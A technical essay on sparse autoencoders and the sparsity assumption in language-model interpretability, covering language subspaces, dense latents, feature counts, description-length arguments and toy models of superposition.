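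Punglia and colleagues removed the ten-dimensional subspace completely and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still identified the language with over 99.7% accuracy, compared with about 9% for guessing, so the subspace doesn't contain all the information about language. But translation also changes the wording and the number of tokens, and the part outside the subspace may reflect these changes. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) raises a similar concern that measured language structure may mix language with script, tokenization or subject matter.

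The subspace affects behaviour. One edit to ten dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the share of answers in the language of the question from 99.8% to 80.6%. It is unknown whether the model also uses the clues that remain outside the subspace.

### Separate features or one compact variable?

Single-language latents and a language subspace can describe the same activation vectors. Suppose a model has ten language features, each with its own direction, and exactly one is active on any text. The language part of the vector then has ten possible positions, which span at most nine dimensions once we subtract their average. A single variable with ten values could produce the same ten positions. In either case, an SAE would probably learn one latent per language, because then only one latent has to be active at a time.

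Steering experiments fit this view. Wong and colleagues added a direction built from their language latents to a model's activation vectors to make it translate into a chosen language. Across three models, their average score for producing the right language and translating well was 21.8. Steering with the difference between average activation vectors, which requires no SAE, scored 20.5.

The evidence therefore supports both descriptions, with language largely separable from content in the middle layers and more conjunctions of the two near the input and output. It does not show that models represent language compactly, in far fewer dimensions than there are languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) provides evidence against this. In the models trained for that study, language information took up more dimensions as the number of languages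 grew, reaching half of the available dimensions.

An experiment with held-out languages could test whether a model represents language as a compact variable or as a separate feature for each language. Researchers would build a language subspace from 30 languages, then test ten others that the model also knows. If the variable is compact, the new languages should lie mostly within the existing subspace, and changing only the position within it should make the model write in a new language without changing the content. If each language has its own direction, this should fail until the missing directions are added. Each held-out language should share a script with some of the original 30 but have no close relatives among the 30. Otherwise, under either hypothesis, a new script could make the test fail, or a similarity like that between Portuguese and Spanish could make it succeed.

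## What does the sparsity assumption rule out?

The sparsity assumption rules out a layer in which so many variables take informative values on every input that the number of active features, k, comes close to the number of dimensions, d. A single variable like language doesn't conflict with the assumption, even though every text has a value for it. Language adds one active feature to every input if each language has a separate feature, or ten if the network stores it as a code of ten numbers. Both are small additions in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

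### The excluded case

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and represents 800 variables that are present on every input. Every activation vector is then a sum of 800 vectors, one for each variable, and a description with 50 active features would leave out most of the variables unless each feature combined many of them. This is a problem for a sparse description only if the variables' values change from one input to the next, because a constant variable adds the same vector every time and the bias absorbs it.

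Elhage and colleagues give the example of neurons in the visual system that encode how fine or coarse a pattern is. White noise contains patterns of every scale, so these neurons have to represent all the scales at once. When all 20 features were active on every input, a toy network with five dimensions represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other 15. More generally, Olah states that m on-off neurons can store only m features if the features can occur in any combination.

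A layer like this could still be interpretable. It would have at most d features, so researchers would only need to find the right d directions. But there would be no superposition to undo, so an SAE would be the wrong tool.

Now suppose a layer has 4,000 dimensions and represents 30 variables, such as language, subject and tense, each with 20 possible values. If every value has its own feature, there are 600 features, of which exactly 30 are active on any input. The average feature is active on 5% of inputs, and k is less than 1% of d. The sparsity assumption still allows the 30 variables to combine freely, so the layer can represent 20³⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁹.

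The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes the stronger claim that sparsity "rules out very compositional notions of feature", so "is this book in English" can be a sparse feature but "language" can't. This is correct about what counts as one feature, but a set of yes-or-no features, one for each language, can still record which language a book is in.

However, splitting the 800 variables into yes-or-no features does not help. Finer values make each feature rarer, but k stays at 800 because each variable still has one value on each input. Only conjunctions of values from different variables lower k. Merging the variables in pairs would halve k to 400, but if each variable has 20 values, the number of features would grow from 16,000 to 160,000.

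### Which dense variables have a sparse description?

Some variables, like "is not about dogs", look dense only because of which value we count as zero. Suppose 95% of texts are prose and the rest are verse, and the network adds a vector a to the activation vector whenever a text is prose. Subtracting the average, 0.95a, leaves 0.05a for prose and −0.95a for verse. An SAE can set the small remainder for prose to zero with little error. In effect, a feature for "is prose", active on 95% of inputs, has become a feature for "is verse", active on 5%.

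Subtracting the average doesn't work for a property that is true of half the inputs, because it leaves 0.5a on one half and −0.5a on the other, and neither is small.

A graded quantity fits the sparsity assumption even less well. If a network represents the size of the object in a picture, and sizes range evenly from 0 to 10, no single value is common enough to serve as the zero. Subtracting the average gives values from −5 to 5, almost none of which are close to zero. The latents of an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so the SAE needs two of them for this quantity, one for "larger than average" and one in the opposite direction for "smaller than average". Each is active on half the inputs, and one or the other is active on nearly all of them.

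SAEs trained on real models contain many such pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Most of those active on more than 30% had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction. To test whether the training method had produced the dense latents, the researchers removed the directions these latents spanned from the activation vectors and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. This is good evidence that the density comes from the activation vectors.

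Some of these latents tracked the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or text. Others tracked how uncertain the model's next-token prediction was, or whether the current word was a content word such as a noun or verb. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

An SAE could also divide a graded quantity into ranges, such as "small", "medium" and "large", if the network stores the quantity along a suitable curve. A latent for "medium" can then respond to the middle stretch alone, just as a straight cut can separate one arc of a circle from the rest. This can't happen if the quantity is stored along a straight line, because the weighted sum in the SAE's encoder only rises or only falls along the line, so the latent can't be zero at both ends and active in between.

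Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The average activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Ten latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, covered overlapping stretches of the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. Only two or three were active at a time, but together they reproduced the curve closely.

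The six dimensions also affect what the model writes. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation vector that lies in these dimensions with the average for a different count, it changed whether the model broke the line. So character count has a dense description in six numbers and a sparser one in ten latents, and both are fairly accurate. Gurnee and colleagues say the sparse description carries a "complexity tax", because it breaks one quantity into many pieces whose interactions all need explaining.

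### A network that draws giraffes

In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 LessWrong dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues, Nanda imagined an SAE with 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. He argued that if half of the latents were interpretable, this would be clear evidence of superposition, because the layer would have eight times as many interpretable directions as dimensions. Lucius Bushnaq replied with a thought experiment about a network that draws animals.

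The user types a request such as "draw me a giraffe". The first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers that describe the animal's properties, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal using only these numbers. These later layers contain no separate representation of a giraffe, just a particular setting of the fifty numbers.

Bushnaq guessed that an SAE trained on the later layers would nonetheless find latents for "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, as long as the requests covered many kinds of animal. This is plausible, because a description with one active latent is much sparser than one with fifty. A larger dictionary would add more specific latents, such as "fat giraffe". A researcher might then conclude that the network represents a huge number of animal features in a small space, when it computes with only fifty variables.

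The two descriptions make different predictions. Suppose nobody has asked for a unicorn, and the early layers haven't learned to represent one. If we set the fifty variables by hand to the values for a unicorn, the later layers will draw it. A network with a separate feature for each known animal would have no unicorn feature to switch on.

Bushnaq argues more broadly that good summary variables are compositional. Temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas because neither can be inferred from the other and they can occur in any combination. A few such variables can therefore describe a very large number of states. Sparse variables, by contrast, have high mutual information, so knowing one helps a lot in predicting the others. Bushnaq concludes that a network that generalizes well would compress them into a smaller set of dense variables.

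The claim about mutual information is too strong. A thousand independent features, each active on one input in a thousand, share no information. Features that exclude one another share some, but not necessarily much. If a thousand animals are equally common and exactly one appears in each request, naming the animal takes about 10.0 bits. Recording the thousand yes-or-no answers as if they were independent takes about 11.4 bits, so only 1.4 bits are redundant. The fifty variables save many entries but little information. The unicorn example is a better argument for using the fifty variables, because it shows that they let the later layers handle new animals.

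The thought experiment is also compatible with k being much smaller than d. Fifty active variables are few in a layer with 4,000 dimensions, even though each variable is dense. But an SAE's training rewards the description with the fewest active latents, and the network may not be using that description.

Giraffe-like latents can still help researchers find the underlying variable. Gurnee and colleagues started with separate latents for stretches of the character count, noticed that they formed a family, and then looked for the curve. Their earlier attempts to study the task without latents had made little progress. Finding this variable was easier than finding the fifty drawing variables would be, because character count is a known quantity that anyone can measure.

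In the discussion, Sam Marks suggested training SAEs on networks with random weights to test how much of an SAE's output reflects the data alone. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* later used an example with 1,000 animals and 50 attributes to argue that a network might use both kinds of feature in the same layer.

### Many tasks, few at a time

The commenter nostalgebraist gave the strongest reply to the giraffe argument. The drawing network does the same task on every input, whereas a language model can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time. It may have a compact set of variables for drawing animals, another for Latin grammar and another for the programming language Rust. A code that included all these variables would be enormous and would waste most of its capacity on nonsensical combinations, such as an animal's height together with the mood of a Latin verb and a position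 in a Rust expression.

The model can save this capacity by using the same dimensions for different things in different tasks. Suppose it can perform 10,000 tasks with 50 variables each, for a total of 500,000 variables. If each input involves one task, 50 variables are active at a time (k = 50), and the average variable is active on one input in 10,000. The variables are then sparse overall, even though all of a task's variables are active whenever that task comes up. The right description would then be a sparse choice of task, with a possibly dense code within each task.

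A method by Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, produces descriptions of almost exactly this form. It divides activation space into up to 32,000 regions, each with its own center and ten directions of variation. If an activation vector x falls in region r, the description is

x ≈ μᵣ + Wᵣ·u

where μᵣ is the center of the region, the columns of Wᵣ are its ten directions, and u is a list of ten numbers. With 8,000 regions, the full dictionary has 88,000 vectors. A vector that clearly belongs to one region uses 11 of them, one for the center and ten for the position inside the region.

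The researchers tested which part of this description holds the variables that a model uses. In Gemma-2-2B, the centers alone were enough to find and change the continent, country or language associated with a named entity, with accuracies of 86%, 59% and 64%, about the same as with the full description. For multiple-choice questions, where the model has to track the position of the right answer, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the ten directions. Some variables therefore depend on a dense code inside a region. But a region is much narrower than a task. It may cover a theme such as film genres, or just the word "National" in different contexts.

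Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of their descriptions, weighted by size, compared with 29% for SAEs. The comparison is not quite even, because they judged an SAE latent by whether a published label fitted the text, and a position inside a region by whether it lay near similar texts and far from different ones.

Some evidence suggests that models also reuse directions across contexts. Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B whose meaning seemed to depend on the text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Strengthening one latent of a pair often moved the model's writing towards the topic that the latent had marked in that text. For the pairs where this worked best, an AI judge could not match 2–5% of the results to either latent when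 it saw examples from the same text, compared with 53–80% when it saw examples from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might still have a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

In the same reply, nostalgebraist also argued that the latents an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary. In the drawing example, the SAE could use 50 latents that are all active together or 1,000 latents for individual animals. The sparsity penalty favors the 1,000. But if the dictionary also has to cover thousands of other tasks, it may not have room for 1,000 latents per task, and the 50 become the better choice. With a single task and a large dictionary, nostalgebraist agreed, the SAE would behave as badly as Bushnaq feared.

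The protection this offers depends on how common the task is. A dictionary with a million latents averages 100 per task across 10,000 tasks, but SAE training doesn't divide them equally. If drawing animals made up a tenth of the data, a thousand animal latents would take up only 0.1% of the dictionary and make the description sparser on a tenth of all inputs. Common tasks are therefore likely to split into conjunctions, while rare tasks may keep their variables or get no latents at all. Researchers can also choose a larger dictionary, which weakens the protection for every task.

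An SAE may fail to record a dense code even when conjunctions don't replace it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the activation vector has a stable part along one direction and random variation spread evenly over many others. If the stable part has length 1 and the variation has a typical total length of 2 across 100 directions, the variation's typical size along each direction is 0.2. An SAE that ignores values below 0.5 would keep the stable direction and usually drop all but one or two of the others, although the variation makes up four-fifths of the vector's squared length. The SAE would show that the model is reasoning but lose most of what distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another.

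*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that each type of SAE is suited to concepts arranged in a particular way. When concepts differed in how many dimensions they took up, or when no flat boundary could separate them, SAEs whose design didn't allow for that property systematically missed them.

The reply also doesn't cover variables that matter in every task. A model has to represent the language of a text whether the text is about animals, Latin or Rust, and it always has to represent its position in a sentence. These variables stay dense no matter how many tasks there are. Whether they are a problem for the sparsity assumption depends on how many exist. In one late layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that affected the first letter of the next token. These were 20% of the dense latents there, which implies a total of about 105 in a layer with 2,304 dimensions.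 The true number of dense variables could be higher, since SAE training penalizes dense latents, but this count is far from the case the assumption rules out.

### Neurons that respond to many things without superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Most neurons are hard to sum up in a few words. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that respond to more than one feature. But the post describes several other ways polysemanticity can happen.

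In the simplest case, a layer has no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could store "dog" along (1, 1) and "tax law" along (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both dogs and tax law, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Adding the two neurons' activations recovers "dog", and subtracting the second from the first recovers "tax law". Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron can even help represent every input without superposition.

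Polysemantic neurons can also result from the computation itself. A small network can multiply two numbers using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

A network can represent two variables, x and y, with neurons that respond to x + y or x − y, not to x or y alone. A researcher who changed one variable at a time would find a neuron that responds when either is large. With only two variables, the network needs no superposition to represent them.

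The layer might not store its features as directions. One study of an image network found that multiplying the activation vector by a constant could change the network's classification from "cougar" to "fire screen". If direction alone determined which features were present, the scaling would have changed only their strength.

A network might use a compositional code without any separate features. For example, it could give each memorized item a binary number and use one neuron for each digit. If the items were numbered from 0 to 15, the neuron for the second digit from the left would be active for items 4 to 7 and 12 to 15, but it wouldn't correspond to any property that those items share. The known mathematical constructions of this kind need extremely large or small weights, so ordinary training probably doesn't produce them. Something similar might still arise when a network has to memorize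 a lot of unrelated data.

Whether this last code involves superposition depends on what we count as a feature. Olah counts conjunctions, which makes the highly distributed code for coloured shapes a case of superposition. If we count digits instead, the same code has four variables and no superposition. Bushnaq's drawing network raises the same problem, since we can count either a thousand animals or fifty variables in its fifty-dimensional space. Nanda's argument from the number of interpretable latents therefore works only if those latents are the network's own features.

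The post gives no example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real language model, and its author suspects that superposition causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe. Rotated features and mixed computations can account for a neuron that responds to two related quantities, but a neuron that responds to both Korean text and academic citations is harder to explain as part of a sensible calculation.

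## Why does a sparse description need so many features?

When only a few features are active on each input, most of the information lies in which ones they are. By arithmetic, conveying the same amount of information with fewer active features requires a longer list to choose from, whatever the network does. The length of a particular list is harder to explain, because the same count can result from rare things in the world, the way researchers train an SAE, or merging variables that the network keeps separate.

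### From frequencies to a count

Because the feature frequencies add up to the average active count, the number of features is

m = average k / average p

If 100 features are active on a typical input and the average feature is active on one input in 100,000, there must be 10 million features. The calculation needs only a fixed list of features and a rule for when each one counts as active. It holds whether or not the features are independent and however the network stores them.

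Because the equation always holds, it can't explain why a list is long. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on each token, so the average latent is active on about one token in 33,000. But the researchers set both numbers, so this figure doesn't measure how rare GPT-4o's own features are.

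### How many patterns can a few features form?

A second calculation starts from the amount of information a description has to carry. If exactly k out of m yes-or-no features are active, the number of possible patterns is C(m,k), the number of ways to choose k items from m. Distinguishing 2^H equally common states, which amounts to H bits of information, takes at least 2^H patterns. C(m,k) is never larger than (e·m/k)^k, where e is about 2.718, so

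m ≥ (k/e)·2^(H/k)

The active count sits in the exponent, so small reductions in k can make m much larger.

Take 40 yes-or-no variables that combine freely, each true half the time. They have 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion, so H is 40. A dense description needs just 40 features, about 20 of them active on a typical input. With a fixed, smaller active count, the list has to be longer:

| Active features (k) | Fewest features that suffice (m) | Value given by the formula |
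|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 59 |
| 4 | 2,268 | 1,507 |
| 2 | 1,482,911 | about 771,500 |
| 1 | about 1.1 trillion | about 404 billion |

The middle column comes from C(m,k) itself. The formula is too low by a factor of up to e, but it shows the same rapid growth.

Requiring exactly k active features rather than at most k makes little difference. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, count all patterns with at most k active features, which lowers the first entry only from 78 to 76. They also point out that there are far more patterns than features. This is why a moderately sparse code can still be practical. With four active at a time, a couple of thousand features can distinguish a trillion states.

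The bound is weaker if active features have graded values. Suppose each value has 128 distinguishable levels, or 7 bits. Four active features then carry 28 bits in their values, and the choice of which four are active only has to supply the other 12. That takes 20 features instead of 2,268. But the values would have to encode unrelated facts, so that "is in English" at strength 3 might mean a physics book and at strength 4 a law book. In a readable description, where a value only measures how strongly its own property is present, it can't replace other features, so graded values help less than the mathematics allows.

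The bound also assumes that all states are equally common. If some are much more common than others, H is less than 40, because it is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a state. If each of the 40 variables were true only 1% of the time, H would be about 3.2 bits, and the variables would already be sparse, with an average k of 0.4. A description can also ignore the rarest combinations and accept some error.

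Uneven use of the features has the opposite effect. A dictionary carries the most information when all its patterns are equally common, so one that relies heavily on a few latents must be longer than the bound. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, correct for this by computing a number of effective features:

F = e^(−Σ qᵢ·ln qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation across all inputs. If 1,000 latents have equal shares, F is 1,000. If ten of them split half the total equally and the other 990 split the rest equally, F is about 200.

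### Sums and products

The bound allows any set of patterns, including ones that no person could read. In the library, the features have meanings. Three of its 35 specific features are active for each book, but only one of its 1,000 conjunctions. A new variable adds its number of values to the first count but multiplies the second:

| Variables (number of values) | Specific features | Conjunctions |
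|---|---|---|
| Language (10) | 10 | 10 |
| + subject (20) | 30 | 200 |
| + decade (5) | 35 | 1,000 |
| + reading level (4) | 39 | 4,000 |
| + length, in ranges (10) | 49 | 40,000 |

A description can also merge only some of the variables. Twelve variables with ten values each have a trillion combinations, or 39.9 bits, nearly the same as the 40 yes-or-no variables. Kept separate, they need 120 features with 12 active. Merging them in threes takes 4,000 features with four active, and merging them in sixes takes 2 million with two active. Both merged descriptions use less than twice the minimum number of features for any yes-or-no code with the same active count. Conjunctions are therefore not an especially wasteful way to reach a low k, because any yes-or-no code that sparse would need roughly as many features.

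All this assumes that each variable has exactly one value per input. If several values can occur together, merging variables can increase k as well as m. An article that mentions three people and three cities activates six features if each feature represents one person or one city, but nine if each represents a pair of a person and a city.

### Where long lists come from

#### Rare things in the world

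Many properties are rare because the things they refer to are rare. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this with frequencies that fall as a power of rank:

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

Here i is a feature's rank by frequency, with 1 the most common, and α sets how quickly frequency falls with rank. If every feature is either present or absent, the best use of n latents is to cover the n most common features, so a larger dictionary adds rarer ones.

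Such a list can become enormous while k grows slowly. Suppose the most common feature is active on every input, the next on half, the next on a third, and so on, which corresponds to α = 0. The average k is then 7.5 for the first thousand features, 14.4 for the first million and 21.3 for the first billion. We can lengthen the list this way without merging or dividing any features. It has no natural end, so the number of features depends on how rare a property we are willing to include.

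#### Rarity from the method

SAE training can also make latents rare. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared eight SAEs trained with the same sparsity penalty on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The SAEs ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, but in each one an average of only 35 to 44 latents were active per token. The average latent was therefore active on one token in 22 in the smallest SAE and one in 2,240 in the largest, although the model and the type of text were the same.

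Lowering the active count also increases the number of features needed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives a formula for the reconstruction error of SAEs trained on GPT-4, based on their size and active count. By this formula, an SAE with 1 million latents and 32 active has the same error as one with 9.6 million and 16 active. With 8 active, it would take about 360 million latents. These figures are rough because the published coefficients are rounded, and the last one extrapolates far beyond the SAEs in the study. But the second halving of the active count multiplies the number of latents by a larger factor than the first, as we would expect from the information bound.

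Graded quantities can use up many latents too. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the SAEs used dozens of latents, each covering a shorter arc. They then simulated an SAE with 100 million latents on data whose most common feature was graded in this way. When the loss on that feature fell slowly enough as latents were added, the SAE found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents to describe the graded one.

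It is unclear whether this happens in practice. When the toy data also varied in distance from the center, as it would if features varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real networks.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that the shape of the activations matters. Across 844 SAEs for all the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the geometry of a layer's activation vectors helped predict how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew. In experiments on artificial surfaces, the error fell more slowly when the surface had more dimensions, and more error remained at the largest dictionary size when the surface was more strongly curved. Some of the latents in a large dictionary may therefore be approximating a shape instead of recording additional properties. The number of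 latents used to approximate a shape also need not match the number of directions the network uses to represent it. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical SAE that divides a curve into 500 segments when the network itself uses 100 directions.

#### Merged combinations

A limit on k rewards merging directly. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove this for a simplified case in which concepts have perpendicular directions and are either fully present or absent. If each latent stands for a single concept, then

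average squared error + average k = average number of concepts present

A book in the library has three properties. If each property had its own latent and only one latent could be active, an SAE would miss two of the properties and have an error of 2, whereas a single latent for all three together would reduce the error to 0. Merging concepts into one latent is worthwhile when they occur together often enough, which can happen even if they are uncorrelated.

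Leask and colleagues found signs that SAE latents in GPT-2 merge simpler features. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries to see whether these were sums of simpler directions. The second SAE used about four of its 2,304 latents for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the larger dictionary did not reduce to the smaller one.

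Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can help separate these causes. A larger dictionary's new latents should carry information that the smaller one lacks if they represent rare things, but overlap with existing latents if they merge features or divide graded quantities. Leask and colleagues found both kinds when they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. They classed 657 latents in the larger SAE as new because their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had unusually large errors where that latent was active.

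But a conjunction can also fall below the similarity threshold and be counted as new. A direction that is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to each of them. So the 657 may include some merged combinations, and the test can't show which of the remaining latents match distinctions the network uses.

### Counting the bits

If a lower k (the number of latents active per input) were always better, the best description would have one latent for every possible input. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best description is instead the one that takes the fewest bits in total. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) used this principle to choose the dictionary size and the number of active elements in sparse coding, well before anyone applied SAEs to language models.

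Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to SAEs. For an SAE with n latents, they estimate the length of one description as at most about

k·(B + log₂ n) bits

Each active latent needs B bits for its value and log₂ n bits to identify it among the n latents. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and B = 7, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

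The other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It also leaves out 7% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

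Their experiment on images of handwritten digits is a fairer comparison, because all the SAEs had the same reconstruction error. An SAE with an intermediate active count gave the shortest descriptions, and its latents resembled pen strokes shared by several digits. Sparser SAEs had larger dictionaries whose latents looked like whole digits, so choosing the lowest active count would have favored those. Denser SAEs had latents for small fragments.

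Minimizing description length can also discourage merging. Suppose two properties are each true of 10% of inputs. An SAE can use one latent for each, or merge them by using three latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". If the properties ever occur together, the three-latent version has a lower average number of active latents (k). But if they are independent and we encode each latent's on-off state separately, three latents take 0.95 bits per input, slightly more than the 0.94 bits for two. If both properties are true together on 5% of inputs, three latents take only 0.86 bits, so merging shortens the description.

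The result is different for variables like language, whose values are mutually exclusive. Under the same way of counting, if all kinds of book are equally common, the library's 35 specific features take 14.0 bits per book and its 1,000 conjunctions take 11.4, like the thousand animals in the drawing example. *activation space interpretability may be doomed* similarly claims that, for two colours and two shapes, the four combined latents have both a lower active count and a shorter description. Encoding mutually exclusive latents separately wastes bits on every variable, so merging variables reduces the waste. Without it, both descriptions would need 10.0 bits.

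These figures leave out the bits needed to record the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore those bits because their number is fixed, so they matter less as the amount of data grows. But most of the bits that conjunctions add are in the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, each direction in a GPT-2 layer takes 5,376 bits, and the library's 965 extra directions take 5.2 million. The conjunctions save 2.6 bits per book, so it takes about 2 million books to make up for this. For the twelve variables with ten values each, a full set of conjunctions would need a trillion directions, which would take more bits than they could save on any realistic amount of text. The SAEs of Leask and colleagues were trained on 300 million tokens, enough to make a library-sized set of conjunctions worthwhile but far too few for a trillion.

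## How many sparse features can a layer hold?

A layer with d dimensions can hold far more than d features, in principle exponentially many, as long as only a few are active at a time. The limit depends mostly on the number of features active at once, k, and on how later layers read them. Computing new features takes much more room than storing them.

### The volume argument

Olah explains the limit by counting states. A layer of d on-off neurons has 2^d possible patterns. If features can combine freely, every combination needs its own pattern, so only d features fit. If no two features are active together, each feature needs only one pattern, so the layer can store almost 2^d features, although reading them back takes a nonlinear step.

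Between these extremes lies what Olah calls limited composition. Features do combine, but only a few at a time, so most conceivable combinations never occur. This leaves "holes" in the space of patterns, which the network can use for additional features. For example, 20 on-off neurons have 1,048,576 patterns. If every allowed combination needs its own pattern, the room is as follows:

| Most features active at once | Features that fit in 20 neurons |
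|---|---|
| No limit | 20 |
| 5 | 42 |
| 3 | 184 |
| 2 | 1,447 |
| 1 | 1,048,575 |

This is the counting argument for the minimum length of a sparse description, used in the opposite direction.

The useful limits on how many features a real layer holds come from asking which features a later layer could read. Counting patterns can't settle the number, because activations vary continuously and, as Shi and colleagues point out, numbers with unlimited precision could distinguish unlimited messages in any number of dimensions.

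### What the toy model learned

Elhage and colleagues fixed a simple way of reading features and let training choose the directions. Their network is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of m feature values, and the activation vector is Wx, which has only d numbers. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of the activation vector with each feature's direction, and the bias and ReLU then set small or negative results to zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x.

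In the artificial data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss multiplied each feature's squared error by the feature's importance. Some networks had five features in two dimensions. Others had 20 features in about five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before.

When all features were active on every input, the networks gave the most important ones a dimension each and left out the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them. At first, two features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. With even sparser features, five shared two dimensions by forming a pentagon. Networks with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

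In the pentagon, sharing can fail when two features are active at once. If we number the features 1 to 5 around it and give each direction a length of 1, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones. But when features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the output shows feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3.

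Elhage and colleagues found that five equally important features formed a regular pentagon when each was active on 5% of inputs. At that rate, two or more features are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, so sharing dimensions causes little interference.

Dense features that share dimensions interfere with each other on every input. A ReLU reduces interference by setting inactive features to zero, but dense features are never inactive, so the network does no better than a linear one. Shi and colleagues show that when a linear readout recovers m independent features of equal variance from d dimensions, the total squared error is at least (m − d) times the variance of one feature. A network reaches this minimum by representing d features perfectly and outputting the average for the rest. Sharing dimensions can't reduce the error further, so each dense feature that the network represents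 gets its own dimension.

In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the network used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity. Doubling the dimensions only doubled the number of features learned. This is consistent with the exponential counts, because each feature was still active equally often, so representing more features meant that more were active at once.

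The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. If only one feature in a group could be active at a time, the networks tended to give those features overlapping directions, opposite ones where possible. They tended to make features that occurred together perpendicular, and merged them into one direction when there were too few dimensions for that. The values of a single variable, such as English and French, should therefore be able to share dimensions with little loss. Every text has both a language and a subject, so it is more important to keep those two variables apart.

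### Reading any combination of features

The toy experiments show what small networks learned in training. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) instead ask what any arrangement of directions could achieve. They assume that the activation vector is a weighted sum of m feature directions, with at most k features active and all values between −1 and 1. The answer depends on how the features are read.

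If any method is allowed, recovering the features takes on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. The compressed sensing method looks for the feature coefficients that reproduce the activation vector exactly and have the smallest sum of absolute values. It must run a new search for every input, whereas a neuron computes a single weighted sum with fixed weights.

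If each feature has to be readable by one fixed linear probe, about k²·log m dimensions are enough. To see why, write qᵢ for the probe of feature i, aⱼ for the direction of feature j and zⱼ for its value. The probe's reading is

qᵢ·x = zᵢ(qᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(qᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

where x is again the activation vector. Suppose each probe equals its feature's direction and has length 1. The first term is then the correct value, and the sum is interference. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, at most k active features contribute at most μ each, so the interference is at most kμ. Keeping it below an error limit ε requires μ = ε/k.

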